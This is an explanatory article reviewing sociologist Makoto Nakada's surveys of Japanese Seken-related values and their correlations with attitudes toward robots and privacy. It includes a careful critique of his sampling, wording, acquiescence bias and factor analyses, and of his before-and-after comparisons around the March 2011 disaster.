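# Makoto Nakada's surveys of Japanese views on Seken, privacy and robots

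## What Seken means and how Nakada surveyed it

Since 1981, the Japanese sociologist Makoto Nakada has surveyed people in Japan, and later in other Asian countries and Germany, on topics such as destiny, wealth, disasters and kindness. From their answers he argues that Japanese people judge robots and privacy through older ideas about what makes a good life. He groups these ideas under Seken, a Japanese word for the traditional, shared world of people and customs in which one lives and is seen. Nakada (2018) remarks in *“Mono no aware” and the Related World Views in Japan and Asia* that hardly anyone else has looked for such links in survey data. His argument therefore depends heavily on his own questionnaires.

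Nakada was a professor at the University of Tsukuba for many years and later took a research post at Meiji University. He studied disasters before he turned to information ethics. His entry in the researcher database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), *Nakada Makoto*, lists projects from 1987 and 1988 on the "disaster culture" of regions prone to natural disasters. Four public grants between 2007 and 2023 supported his later comparisons of values across Asia. NII lists the last grant as ¥3.64 million over six years.

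### Seken, Shakai and Ba

Seken combines *se*, which means time or the passing state of this world, with *ken*, which means a place or the space between things. Nakada (2021) writes in *Japanese and East Asian values as alternative world views* that the word translates a Sanskrit term and that Japanese speakers have used it for more than a thousand years. He finds Buddhist, Confucian and Shinto ideas in it, along with shared memories of wars and disasters. He uses Shakai, the modern Japanese word for society, for the Westernised realm of law, rights and institutions, and he argues that Japanese people live in Seken and Shakai at the same time.

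Ba, "place", is harder to define. Nakada takes it from the philosopher Kitaro Nishida (1870–1945), who wrote of a place, *basho*, where experience has not yet split into an observing mind and the thing it observes. Nakada uses Ba to mean the shared setting in which things, people and events take on meaning together. He acknowledges that Ba and Seken overlap.

Seken, Shakai and Ba can all shape how people read about a crime in the newspaper. Capurro (2005) reports in *Privacy. An Intercultural Perspective* that Nakada's students were keen to learn the circumstances of a homicide in Tsuchiura, a city near their university. Their wish makes sense from the perspective of Seken, in which who the suspect is depends on family, work and neighbours, and a reader who knows nothing of these does not yet understand what happened. From the perspective of Shakai, the same details are personal information,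 and publishing them may violate someone's rights. Ba here is the setting that connects the reader, suspect, victim and town, and it gives the details a significance they would not have as entries in a file.

The case comes from an article Nakada wrote with Takanori Tamura, whose doctoral thesis he supervised. In *Japanese conceptions of privacy*, Nakada and Tamura (2005) argued that Japanese ideas of privacy draw on both Seken and Shakai, so a concept that looks Western on the surface rests on different values. Western privacy law protects the self as the most precious thing a person has, but a Japanese tradition of "denial of self" (*musi*) gives that protection less of a foundation. Nakada and Tamura added a third realm, Ikai, a dangerous and attractive "other world" opposed to both Seken and Shakai.

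Rafael Capurro, a philosopher of information ethics at Stuttgart Media University, wrote the companion article after an online dialogue with the two. He traced Western privacy to the belief in a continuous, independent self, and contrasted this with the psychiatrist Bin Kimura's description of the Japanese self as changing with situations and relationships. But he also observed that Western newspapers are full of detailed crime stories, with pictures and interviews. Curiosity about a murder is therefore not enough to indicate Seken. One would also have to show that Japanese readers want the details for a different reason.

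Nakada was less sure of the contrast than his later articles might suggest. *Intercultural Information Ethics*, by Nakada and Capurro, reproduces emails between them from 2006 in which Nakada asked whether modern Western culture might have its own hidden tradition of a self that depends on context. In *An Intercultural Dialogue on Roboethics* (Nakada and Capurro, 2013), Capurro suggested that the debate over robots as autonomous agents was a Western import and belonged to Shakai, while robots themselves fitted easily into the Japanese Ba because Japanese minds do not see them as a threat. He called this an impression, and testing it would require evidence of the kind that Nakada collects.

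Nakada cites a critic of Seken, the legal scholar Naoki Sato, who thinks it depends on insiders exchanging gifts and favours and leaves no room for selfless love of strangers. Nakada instead looks for a living source of values in Seken, and that preference shaped what he included in the questionnaire.

### From disaster interviews to a list of statements

The questionnaire grew out of the idea that earthquakes are a punishment from heaven, or *tenken*. The social thinker Ikutaro Shimizu had pointed out that some Japanese described the Great Kanto Earthquake of 1923 this way. Shimizu thought the idea expressed more than gloom because it gave people meaning in a senseless natural event. Nakada wanted to know why such a view had survived in modern Japan and how it fitted with people's other values.

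Nakada and Osamu Hiroi of the University of Tokyo studied the question in Ofunato, a port in Iwate Prefecture on the north-east coast. They drew up a sample of 800 residents aged 20 to 69, and interviewers questioned 628 of them face to face between 19 and 24 September 1981, a response rate of 78.5 per cent. The survey found that the old view of disasters persisted. It was associated with belief in destiny, a particular feeling for nature, and opinions on whether precautions against disasters work. Nakada admits that he could not explain these links at the time.

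Nakada kept asking the questions in the Tokyo region and elsewhere, and came to call the set "Seken and destiny views". He then used it in a project on the environment with Shunji Mikami of Toyo University. Concern for the environment was linked to belief in destiny, altruism, criticism of selfishness, distrust of material pleasure and doubt about the power of science, but not to individual personality. In later surveys, the set also seemed to be linked to political interest and to views on nuclear power, privacy and robots.

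Where do the statements come from? In the 2021 article Nakada names four sources:

- the writings of Japanese thinkers such as Nishida, the philosopher Tetsuro Watsuji and the critic Hideo Kobayashi
- his own depth interviews with Japanese and other Asian people
- press reports about Japanese attitudes to disasters and wars
- psychological scales of Japanese personality and values

Nakada's slightly earlier account, *Rediscovery of an Existential-Cultural-Ethical Horizon* (2020), lists the first three sources but has discussions with Western scholars such as Capurro in place of the scales. The difference matters because items from an established scale usually come with some evidence of how respondents understand them, while a sentence based on a philosopher's ideas does not. A statement drawn from books about the Japanese mind may also seem distinctively Japanese to its author even though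 people anywhere would agree with it.

The main Seken-related statements, some in Nakada's English and some shortened, are these:

- In modern life people have become too distant from nature.
- "People will become corrupt if they become too rich" (he labels this "honest poverty").
- "People have a certain destiny, no matter what form it takes."
- Science cannot explain many things in the world ("denial of natural science").
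- Too many people in this country today care only about themselves.
- In today's world individuals are helpless on their own.
- What seems cheerful in today's world is only superficial.
- "Doing your best for other people is good for you" ("belief in kindness").
- Great natural disasters are a warning from heaven.

Recent surveys add the statement that summer fireworks and fireflies can seem beautiful because they are short-lived. This statement represents *mono no aware*, sensitivity to the beauty of things that do not last.

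Some of the labels are stronger than the sentences they cover. The statement that science leaves many things unexplained is labeled "denial of natural science", though plenty of working scientists would agree with it. The Japanese statement about kindness says that what you do for others will one day come back to you as a benefit, but the English translation largely loses this idea of reciprocity. The sentence about heaven also changed between surveys, from a "scourge" of heaven in the Tokyo surveys of 1995 and 2000 to a warning in the later ones.

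The nine statements measure something close to moral unease about modern life, joined to a belief in destiny. None contains the word Seken, and none concerns gossip, reputation or the fear of what the neighbours will think, although Seken is a world in which one is seen. All nine are also worded so that agreement indicates the same outlook. Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements regardless of their content, would therefore raise every figure.

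In his tables Nakada adds together the people who "agree" and those who "somewhat agree". He reports, for example, that 80.4 per cent of respondents in the 2014 survey in Tohoku, the north-eastern region, accept that wealth corrupts, but the figure does not show how many agreed only somewhat. The Japanese answer categories are softer still, since respondents say whether they can sympathise with a view, which they can do without thinking it true. Nakada accepts this for the statement about heaven, where he takes agreement to express a symbolic association, not a rejection of scientific explanations of disasters. That is a sensible reading, but it also means that a high percentage is weak evidence of what people literally believe.

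### The surveys and their samples

The table lists the surveys that Nakada uses most. "Tohoku" stands for the prefectures of Fukushima, Miyagi and Iwate, which the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 hit hardest. A dash marks a detail that his survey notes don't specify.

| Place | Year | Number | Age | How chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofunato | 1981 | 628 (of 800) | 20–69 | – (face-to-face interviews) |
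| Tokyo | 1995 | 587 | 20 and over | Random |
| Tokyo metropolitan area | 2000 | 611 | 20 and over | Random |
| Tohoku | 2011 | 744 | 25–44 | Quota, internet users |
| Tohoku | 2014 | 600 or 729 | 25–44 | Quota |
| Tohoku | 2016 | 600 | 25–44 | Quota |
| Tohoku | 2018 | 600 | 25–44 | Quota |
| Parts of Tohoku and Kanto | 2020 | 600 | 25–44 | – |
| Germany (Tübingen) | 2003 | 300 | – | University students |
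| China (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou) | 2010 | 481 | 25–44 | – |
| China (same cities) | 2015 | 300 | 25–44 | – |
| Thailand (Chulalongkorn University) | 2012 | 141 | – | University students |
| Thailand | 2017 | 300 | 25–44 | – |
| Taiwan (National Chengchi University) | 2014 | 181 | – | University students |
| South Korea (Seoul, Busan) | 2016 | 300 | 30–39 | Internet users |
| Vietnam (Hanoi, Ho Chi Minh City) | 2017 | 300 | 25–44 | Quota |
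| Indonesia | 2018 | 250 | 25–44 | Quota |

Researchers who choose participants at random can calculate how far the result may lie from the true figure for the whole population. For a quota sample, a research company instead recruits people until the shares of age, sex and region match the official statistics. The sample may still differ from the population in other ways. For example, people who answer online questionnaires may have more time, or more opinions, than their neighbours. The Tohoku surveys also leave out everyone over 44, the group one would expect to hold traditional views most firmly, so they may understate such views in the region.

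The papers differ on some details. Nakada gave the size of the 2014 Tohoku sample as 600 people in 2018 and as 729 in 2021. Both articles print the same 80.4 per cent for the statement on wealth, so the error is probably in the description, not the data. The difference in size matters little. If the sample had been random, the margin of error around an answer of 50 per cent would have been 4.0 points with 600 people and 3.6 with 729. The basis of the quotas is less clear. For 2016, the Japanese article refers to population statistics for the three prefectures, whereas Nakada refers to a government report on internet users in 2010, who are a different group.

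### Correlation, factor and Cronbach's alpha

Nakada bases his argument less on percentages than on how answers to different statements relate to each other, and three statistical terms recur in his work. A correlation coefficient is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together. A factor is a single score built from several statements whose answers tend to be correlated. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer a group of statements treated as one scale. It usually falls between 0 and 1, and researchers commonly want it to reach about 0.7.

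Asterisks in his tables mark correlations that chance alone would seldom produce. With 600 respondents, even weak correlations are marked, with one asterisk for a coefficient of about 0.08 and two for about 0.11. Squaring a coefficient gives the share of the variation that the two sets of answers have in common, which is roughly 1 per cent for 0.11 and still only 9 per cent for 0.3.

The 2014 Tohoku survey shows how he uses factors and alpha. Nakada picked six statements, among them the ones on destiny and fireflies, one on holding memorial services for worn-out robots and computers, and one on how too much worry about privacy stops friends from speaking frankly. They formed one factor with an alpha of 0.737, which he found astonishing for sentences with so little in common. The number is less surprising once one works backwards from it. For *k* statements with an average correlation of *r*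 between them, and a similar spread of answers on each,

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *k* = 6 and α = 0.737, the average correlation between statements, *r*, is about 0.32, so six moderately related statements are enough to produce this α. Because all six invite agreement, acquiescence (the tendency to agree regardless of content) could explain part of the correlation.

In 2016 the six statements from 2014 no longer formed the factor. Nakada thought that people's outlook in the region might have changed in those two years. After more trial and error, he combined some of the old statements with new ones about helping elderly neighbours in a disaster and got an alpha of 0.861. But a researcher who tries many combinations and keeps the most consistent one will usually get a good alpha, partly by luck. A better test is to try the same statements on a new sample, and the 2014 set failed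 that test in 2016.

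## Answers before and after the March 2011 disaster

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused a tsunami that destroyed homes and killed thousands of people. Radiation from an accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant forced residents to leave. Experts had said nuclear power was safe, so the accident could have changed how people felt about other technologies, including robots.

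Finding out whether the disaster changed people's views requires answers to the same questions, from the same kind of people, before and after it. The surveys in Nakada's tables don't provide this, because the earlier ones come from the Tokyo region and the later ones from Tohoku. Nakada was well placed to collect such answers, and had even carried out his 1981 survey in Ofunato, which the tsunami later struck.

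### Robots and privacy

Within three months of the disaster, Nakada gave a talk called "Japanese Seken-Views on Privacy and Robots: Before and After March 11, 2011" at a computer ethics conference in Milwaukee. *東アジアにおける人間観・世界観、社会観、インターネット観の関係性に関する国際比較* (Nakada 2013), his final report on a grant for 2010 to 2012, dates the conference to 31 May–2 June. The first post-disaster survey on its list ran from 19 to 21 August, so the talk cannot have included those answers. NII lists the published paper under a title that does not mention the disaster, *Japanese views on privacy and robots in Japanese ethical Ba (place)*.

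Nakada (2012), in *Robots and Privacy in Japanese, Thai and Chinese Cultures*, argued that one cannot understand attitudes to robots and privacy without knowing what people think a good and virtuous life is. Nakada's *2012 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* makes the stronger claim that Seken-related views determine what Japanese people think of privacy, the internet, technology and robots. If so, any shift in Seken-related views after the disaster should have also shifted views on those topics. Testing this would require figures for both sets of views from before and after March 2011, but the final grant report prints no percentages for robots or privacy from either period. Nakada's later tables of repeated questions omit both topics, so they don't show whether people became more or less willing to accept robots.

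In September 2011 Nakada also surveyed 123 students at the University of Tsukuba and put the same questions to 274 foreign students there. He and two colleagues wrote the questions, which were mainly about what the students had experienced since 11 March. He had surveyed 431 students at Tsukuba and two other universities in 2010, but the grant report does not compare their answers with those from 2011. He then published two papers in a 2012 Tsukuba volume, one on how people lived through the disaster and the other, written with a colleague, Matsueda, on how unequally it affected them.

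The August survey of 744 people in Tohoku did lead Nakada to a claim about robots, by an indirect route. He took six things that had left an impression on people during the disaster:

- the loss of familiar shops
- fear of the tsunami
- fear during the shaking
- anxiety about aftershocks
- the work of soldiers, police and firefighters
- the evacuation of foreigners

He then used principal component analysis, which can plot survey items so that those with similar patterns of answers lie close together. The six memories formed a cluster, apart from a seventh item, the statement that the disaster had taught people the importance of ordinary life. Nakada concluded in his 2018 article that people both have an experience and watch themselves having it. In a plot of the 2014 data, *mono no aware* and several statements about robots fell in nearly the same place as the seventh item had. He took this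 to mean that people contemplate robots from the same detached viewpoint.

A simpler explanation is that the plots may separate two types of question rather than two layers of the mind. The six items in the cluster are memories, while the seventh item, *mono no aware* and the robot statements are opinions with which people could sympathise or not. Another item that Nakada found at the viewpoint of detached observation supports this explanation. It is the opinion that taking office stationery home for private use is not so bad. Nakada explains that people are always judging such conduct for themselves, but almost any opinion would qualify by that standard.

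### The repeated statements

Nakada has much more evidence on the Seken-related statements. The table combines the percentages of agreement from his 2018 article and 2020 paper. The 1995 and 2000 columns show results from the Tokyo surveys.

| Statement | 1995 | 2000 | 2011 | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too distant from nature | 73.6 | – | 78.0 | 71.2 | 68.9 | 69.6 |
| Wealth corrupts | 83.7 | 81.5 | 87.0 | 80.4 | 75.9 | 75.7 |
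| People have a destiny | 84.4 | 79.0 | 82.4 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 75.5 |
| Science cannot explain many things | 88.5 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 81.8 | 80.2 | 82.9 |
| Too many selfish people | 85.5 | 88.3 | 80.3 | 76.8 | 75.6 | 77.5 |
| Individuals are powerless | 71.9 | 64.8 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 71.3 | 72.3 |
| Cheerfulness is superficial | 73.3 | 65.6 | 72.7 | 70.0 | 71.3 | 72.8 |
| Kindness comes back to you | – | 68.1 | 74.3 | 66.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
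| Disasters are a scourge of heaven | 62.7 | 49.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Disasters are a warning from heaven | – | – | 60.2 | 59.0 | 56.4 | 58.8 |
| Fireworks and fireflies (*mono no aware*) | – | – | – | – | 37.2 | 48.5 |

The statement on powerlessness looks most like an effect of the disaster. Agreement rose from 64.8 per cent of 611 people in 2000 to 77.8 per cent of 744 people in 2011, an increase of 13 points. Could chance in the choice of respondents explain it? For two random samples, the standard error of the difference is

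√(0.648 × 0.352 / 611 + 0.778 × 0.222 / 744) ≈ 0.025,

or about 2.5 points. Multiplying the unrounded value by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of 4.8 points, so the true difference would lie between roughly 8 and 18 points. The rise is too large to be sampling error.

But the calculation only shows that the two groups differed, and the disaster was not the only possible reason. The 2000 survey covered Tokyo-area adults of all ages, while the 2011 survey covered Tohoku internet users aged 25 to 44. Younger adults may feel more powerless than older ones, and people in Tohoku may have felt more powerless than people in Tokyo long before the tsunami. The surveys were also eleven years apart. Nakada's data cannot separate these influences from the effect of the disaster.

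The size of the rise also depends on the starting year. It is only 5.9 points when measured from 1995, when 71.9 per cent agreed. Responses to the other statements do not suggest a simple effect of the disaster either. Between 2000 and 2011, agreement that there are too many selfish people fell by 8 points. Agreement that science leaves many things unexplained barely changed, although one might have expected a nuclear accident to raise it.

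A 2008 survey mentioned in the grant report may be a better baseline. It covered 500 internet users aged 25 to 44, with quotas for age and sex like those used in 2011. Comparing it with the Tohoku survey would at least remove the difference in age and internet use. But the report does not say where the survey was done or what the answers were, and Nakada leaves it out of his later tables.

The four Tohoku surveys are much more alike, but all of them took place after the disaster. Nakada asked about nine statements in both 2011 and 2014, and agreement with each fell between those years, by 1.2 points (the warning from heaven) to 7.8 points (kindness). Most of the figures then levelled off, though agreement that wealth corrupts had fallen by 11.3 points by 2018. Perhaps the disaster had made people more serious about life and the mood then faded. Or the 2014 respondents may have been less inclined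 to agree with survey statements in general, which would explain why agreement fell on subjects as different as destiny and kindness. A Tohoku survey from 2010 would help to decide between these explanations, because a fading mood should bring the figures back towards their level before the disaster.

The respondents also changed. By 2018, those who were 38 or older in 2011 had passed the age limit, and people who were 18 to 24 at the time of the disaster had replaced them.

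Large shifts can also occur without a disaster on that scale. Agreement with the statement about fireworks and fireflies rose 11.3 points, from 37.2 to 48.5 per cent, between December 2016 and December 2018, in two well-matched surveys of the same age group in the same prefectures. The rise in powerlessness between 2000 and 2011 was only slightly larger, at 13 points, and came from two badly matched surveys, so it is weak evidence of anything in particular.

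Nakada mostly uses these percentages to make the more modest point that the old views survive, and they do support it. Apart from the statement on fireworks and fireflies, every statement won majority agreement in nearly every survey that included it. The only exception was in 2000, when 49.5 per cent agreed with the statement on the scourge of heaven.

### From scourge to warning

Answers to the statement about heaven should be the most sensitive to a disaster, but its wording changed from "scourge" to "warning" between the 2000 and 2011 surveys. Someone who has just seen neighbours drown may reject the idea that a disaster is punishment for what people have done, yet accept that it is a warning to change. The English wording also changed from frequent disasters to huge ones. Nakada's 2018 article adds to the uncertainty by printing the later statement in two forms, one about the recent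 frequency of disasters and one about great disasters.

Agreement appears to have risen from 49.5 per cent in 2000 to 60.2 per cent in 2011, but the two surveys used different statements and sampled different populations. The comparison between 1995 and 2000 is more reliable because the wording was the same and both samples were random. Agreement fell by 13.2 points between those years. Memories of the earthquake that devastated Kobe in January 1995 may have raised that year's figure, but without a survey from before 1995 this is only a guess. Under the newer wording, agreement hardly changed between 2011 and 2018.

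### Nuclear workers before the accident

In 2007 Nakada and his team surveyed 599 technical and public relations employees of the nuclear power industry. He returned to the results in his 2021 article to ask why a country with such ethical views of life had run into such trouble. The employees tended to agree that a nuclear plant "cannot be absolutely safe" because nuclear power cannot be separated from human beings. Most also agreed that people can feel safe with nuclear power because they can trust technology. Nakada calls these two views a serious contradiction.

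These answers need not contradict each other. An airline passenger can know that no aircraft is absolutely safe and still board without fear. Each statement also combines an opinion with a reason for it, so an employee who agreed may have had only one in mind. The links between employees' answers are more informative. Employees who believed that nuclear power was safe and necessary tended to regard natural science as reliable and nature as a source of benefits. Those with doubts were more likely to agree that science has limits and to see nature as something to protect as well as use.

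Four years before the accident, people in the industry who doubted science also tended to doubt a particular technology. Nakada reports no later survey of the same workforce, so his figures cannot show whether the accident changed these views.

### A poll that kept its questions

Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy ran a poll with a more suitable design. Every month from November 2009 to March 2012, it put largely the same questions online to at least 60 people of each sex from every age group between the teens and the sixties. The science ministry, MEXT, published the results in a white paper. According to MEXT's *S&T Policy at Stake* (2012), when asked whether they found scientists' statements trustworthy, 12 to 15 per cent of respondents gave a firm "yes" before the disaster and about 6 per cent did afterwards.

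Adding those who answered "rather yes" gives 75.9 per cent in May and June 2010, 84.5 per cent that autumn and 66.3 per cent in May and June 2011. Trust was evidently not steady before the disaster, but it fell by 9.6 points even from the lower of the two 2010 figures, and it had not recovered by early 2012. The respondents were volunteers from an internet panel, so the levels may not match the whole population. The fall is more credible than the levels because the institute recruited people the same way before and after the disaster.

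Agreement with Nakada's statement that science cannot explain many things shows no such change, at 88.3 per cent in 2000 and 88.2 per cent in 2011. The samples differ, and this statement concerns the limits of science rather than trust in scientists. Someone who believes that science has limits can still trust scientists completely, and can lose that trust without changing their mind about what science can explain. A questionnaire limited to the Seken-related statements could therefore easily miss a collapse of trust in experts.

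The institute changed its usual wording once, in April 2011, when it asked how far people agreed that scientists' statements are trustworthy. Only 40.6 per cent agreed. Trust may have been at its lowest that month, or the new format may have drawn fewer positive answers. MEXT advises against comparing the April result directly with the others.

MEXT also reports a change in a view closer to the debate about robots, that human beings cannot control science and technology. The share of people who agreed or rather agreed was 18.2 per cent in Greater Tokyo in November 2009 and 39.4 per cent in a nationwide sample in December 2011. Both samples were random, but different organisations ran the surveys and the area changed, so this comparison has part of the same problem as Nakada's comparison of Tokyo with Tohoku.

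The December 2011 survey asked people to pick, from a list, what Japanese technology should have been able to do before the earthquake, and then what it had failed to do when the earthquake came. One item was robots that could work in extreme conditions after a nuclear accident. People answering about this item were judging Japanese engineering, so someone disappointed by the robots at Fukushima might still welcome one in a nursing home.

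## How views of life relate to views on robots and privacy

Nakada's surveys include the statement that care by robots seems convenient but leaves the people who receive it more isolated from society. This statement concerns loneliness, not whether people would want a care robot. The wording matters because he and his colleagues have used statements like this to draw conclusions about how readily Japanese people accept robots.

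### What the statements measure

Before rating the robot statements, respondents read that robots had begun to enter deeply into human life and that people in the West were seriously debating the ethical problems. In *Life and Death in the Information Society*, Nakada (2020) quotes this introduction and gives the results for seven statements from the Tohoku survey of December 2016.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed (%) |
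|---|---|
| Self-driving cars seem convenient, but a machine cannot take responsibility for driving, so careless use is a problem | 43.7 |
| Self-driving cars seem convenient, but they would leave life-or-death decisions to a machine, so careless use is a problem | 42.1 |
| Self-driving cars prevent human error, so they are fine if they make driving safer | 40.9 |
| It is good to use robots to teach children at school so that they learn more | 33.5 |
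| People should hold more memorial services for worn-out robots and computers, as they do for old needles | 31.0 |
| Care by robots seems convenient but isolates the people who receive it | 30.0 |
| It is good to use robots in battle so that fewer people are killed or hurt | 26.7 |

The same survey included statements that robots should one day have rights like those of fetuses or coma patients, that leaving children with a robot is better than leaving them alone, and that people may come to feel affection for robots as they do for mountains and rivers.

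Trusting a robot means being willing to depend on it when something is at stake. The statements on self-driving cars come closest to this, because a passenger's life depends on the car. But the two statements that express worry are about careless use, which someone who trusts the technology can also oppose. In Nakada's English version of the safety statement, self-driving cars will improve society because they are safer than human drivers, but the Japanese version only expresses approval of them if they increase safety. A person who doubts that they will can still agree with it.

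The other statements measure trust less directly. The care statement measures a moral worry, since someone may be sure that a robot will not drop a patient and still expect the patient to be lonely. The childcare statement is easier to agree with because it compares the robot with no care at all. The statements about memorial services and affection measure sympathy, which people can also feel for things they never depend on. For example, another of Nakada's statements is about wanting to thank the space probe Hayabusa for struggling back to Earth. Answers on robot rights depend partly on what people think fetuses and coma patients are owed.

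Nakada (2019), in *Robots seen from the perspectives of Japanese culture, philosophy, ethics and aida*, says that the responsibility of robots is not a "hot" topic in Japan. Yet of the seven statements in the table, respondents agreed most with the one on responsibility. Perhaps they shared the opinion he gave in his 2018 article, that a robot is a machine and so obviously cannot be responsible for anything.

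Three statements concern privacy:

- If people worry too much about privacy, even friends may no longer be able to speak frankly.
- When a crime occurs, one wants to know something of the suspect's family and job in order to understand what the crime means.
- Talking about one's illnesses or small failures brings friends closer than boasting does.

All three statements treat openness between people as valuable, but none is about giving personal information to a company, a government or a machine. A person who tells friends about an illness may well hide it from an insurer. The statement about suspects also already contains the motive that Nakada wants to find, so agreement with it cannot show that Japanese readers have a different reason from the curious Western readers Capurro mentioned.

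Robots and privacy were not high on respondents' list of concerns in 2016. When Nakada let them choose any number of issues that Japan should tackle, 16.7 per cent chose robots in care and 18.3 per cent chose the protection of personal information, compared with 42.8 per cent for the ageing population and low birth rate. He notes that people have almost no dealings with robots but still give opinions on them. Such opinions may be loosely held, in which case the wording of a statement can affect the answers more.

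### The 2016 correlations

In 2016 Nakada correlated six of the robot statements with ten views of life. The table shows five of these views, and its last row gives the average for all ten.

| View of life | Care robots isolate | Robot rights | Robot care for children | Cars: life or death | Cars: responsibility | Cars: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth corrupts | 0.326 | 0.051 | 0.084 | 0.391 | 0.439 | 0.217 |
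| People have a destiny | 0.300 | 0.039 | 0.106 | 0.326 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Science cannot explain many things | 0.348 | 0.049 | 0.078 | 0.405 | 0.409 | 0.216 |
| Disasters are a warning from heaven | 0.267 | 0.235 | 0.094 | 0.286 | 0.284 | 0.021 |
| *Mono no aware* | 0.285 | 0.195 | 0.131 | 0.273 | 0.275 | 0.220 |
| Average of all ten | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The belief that wealth corrupts had a correlation of 0.326 with worry about care robots, so the two sets of answers share about 11 per cent of their variation (0.326² ≈ 0.106). If half of all respondents had agreed with each statement, a correlation of this size would mean that about two-thirds of those who thought that wealth corrupts also worried about care robots, compared with about one-third of everyone else.

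The correlation is 0.439 for responsibility in self-driving cars, which accounts for 19 per cent of the variation. The correlation for robot rights is 0.051, which is not statistically significant and accounts for less than 0.3 per cent of the variation.

Nakada calls correlations from this survey strong, partly because, he says, it is hard to find so many significant ones in a survey with many respondents. A large sample makes significant correlations easier to find.

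Most of the ten views express unease about modern life, and on average they correlate most strongly with the three statements that express unease about modern machines. The correlations with approval of safer cars are weaker, and those with robot childcare are weaker still. Much of the table may therefore reflect a general distrust of novelty among people who think that wealth corrupts and science has limits. Such distrust would produce the same pattern in a country without the concept of Seken.

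The row on disasters fits Nakada's ideas better. People who saw disasters as a warning from heaven were somewhat more willing to give robots rights (0.235), but about as likely as others to approve of self-driving cars on safety grounds (0.021). A general dislike of new technology would not lead people to favour robot rights, but a habit of finding meaning in lifeless things might. That habit would still explain less than 6 per cent of the variation in support for robot rights.

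### The contemplative factor of 2014

Nakada bases his larger claim on his six-statement factor from the 2014 Tohoku survey. It combines the statements on destiny, fireflies, old robots and privacy with one that it is natural to cherish the lifeless earth and one about valuing one's own life more after hearing of people who sacrificed themselves for others. He called it "contemplative self-(observing) consciousness". The next table gives some correlations for this factor and for "alexithymia", a second factor he built for comparison. A dash means he printed no figure, and "n.s." means the correlation was not significant.

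| Statement or concern (shortened) | Contemplative factor | Alexithymia factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness if a disaster destroyed one's home | 0.623 | – |
| Reluctance to break a robot, because its maker put heart into it | 0.574 | – |
| Being moved by the robot hero Astro Boy's self-sacrifice | 0.553 | 0.101 |
| Talking about one's illnesses or failures brings friends closer | 0.538 | 0.095 |
| Distress at plans for robot soldiers | 0.537 | n.s. |
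| Falling ill or having an accident | 0.441 | n.s. |
| Interest in the global environment | 0.429 | 0.137 |
| Wanting to know a suspect's family and job | 0.426 | n.s. |
| Robots are good for teaching children | 0.361 | 0.098 |
| A robot is better than leaving a small child alone | 0.278 | 0.085 |

The size of the 2014 sample is uncertain, but the asterisks in Nakada's original table also suggest 729 people rather than 600. He marks a coefficient of 0.098 as significant at the 1 per cent level, which is correct for a sample of 729. With 600 people, the coefficient would have to be about 0.105.

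Nakada suggests that, from a detached viewpoint, robots and artificial intelligence look like any other events in a life. This would explain why a single score is associated with answers on robots, privacy, politics and the environment, which have no logical connection. In his 2020 paper on robots and self-driving cars, he goes further and writes that life, death, care for others and feelings about robots "merge into an oneness".

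But the factor could equally measure how easily people are moved. Its highest correlation in the table is with sadness at losing a home, which has nothing to do with technology, and it correlates more with pity for robots than with approval of their practical uses. The two statements about letting robots teach or look after children have the lowest correlations, so people who feel for robots are only a little more likely to rely on them.

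Some of the correlation also arises because the factor overlaps with the answers it is compared with. It includes a statement about honouring old robots, so it will naturally correlate with reluctance to break one. It also includes a statement about frankness between friends, so it correlates with talking about one's failures. If the robot statement alone had a correlation of 0.6 with reluctance to break robots, and the factor were a simple sum of its six statements, removing that statement would lower the factor's correlation from 0.574 to about 0.49, so most of the link would remain.

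A more serious problem is that the factor did not reappear in 2016. The factor that replaced it correlated with worry about care robots (0.428) and about cars making life-or-death decisions (0.429). Nakada saw the same contemplative outlook in the new factor, but it included concern for elderly neighbours in a disaster. People who worry about how an old woman living alone would escape a flood have an obvious reason to worry about leaving her with a robot, so a hidden unity of life isn't needed to explain the connection.

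### The habit of agreeing

Nakada compares his factor to the "authoritarian personality", which the philosopher Theodor Adorno and colleagues described in 1950 as a general attitude towards the world. Both questionnaires have a flaw that critics soon noticed in Adorno's. Their statements are worded so that a tendency to agree with statements, whatever their content, raises the score.

Psychologists can measure acquiescence by counting how often someone agrees with statements that have little to do with each other. Tasaki and Shin (2017) used a model of this kind in *日本人の回答バイアス* ("Response bias among the Japanese") to compare Japanese, Korean and American participants. The Japanese showed an acquiescent style, agreeing more than they chose extreme answers, but they acquiesced less than the Americans and chose the midpoint more often. Acquiescence is therefore a concern in Japanese surveys,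 but it is not unique to them. It complicates Nakada's interpretation because he takes agreement across unrelated statements as a sign of a deeper unity, while these psychologists treat it as a bias.

The answers on self-driving cars seem to reflect acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements regardless of their content. People who thought that wealth corrupts were more likely to worry about responsibility (a correlation of 0.439) and also more likely to approve of the cars on grounds of safety (0.217). A nine-statement factor on ties to one's community also correlated with both the worry (0.371) and the approval (0.312). Someone could reasonably hold both views, since a car can be safer than a human driver and still leave nobody to blame after a crash. But one would expect worried people to approve less, and acquiescence would explain why they approved more, even if they hadn't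 reasoned this way.

If beliefs about wealth have no real connection with either robot rights or approval of safer cars, acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements, would account for a correlation of 0.05 with robot rights and 0.22 with safer cars. Subtracting the larger figure from 0.439 leaves half of it. This estimate is crude, because people who agree out of habit may do so more readily with a reasonable-sounding sentence about safety than with an odd one about robot rights. Still, it suggests that acquiescence inflates the correlations but does not fully account for them.

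The alexithymia factor also suggests that people weren't mostly agreeing out of habit. Alexithymia is difficulty in recognising and describing one's own feelings, although Nakada's three statements are looser: hardly ever daydreaming, not wishing for better looks and not worrying much about illness. Agreement raises the score here too. The alpha is only 0.666, but with three statements that implies an average correlation of 0.40 between them, higher than the 0.32 for the six contemplative statements. Habitual agreement would make this factor correlate well with everything else, but its highest coefficient in Nakada's table is 0.137.

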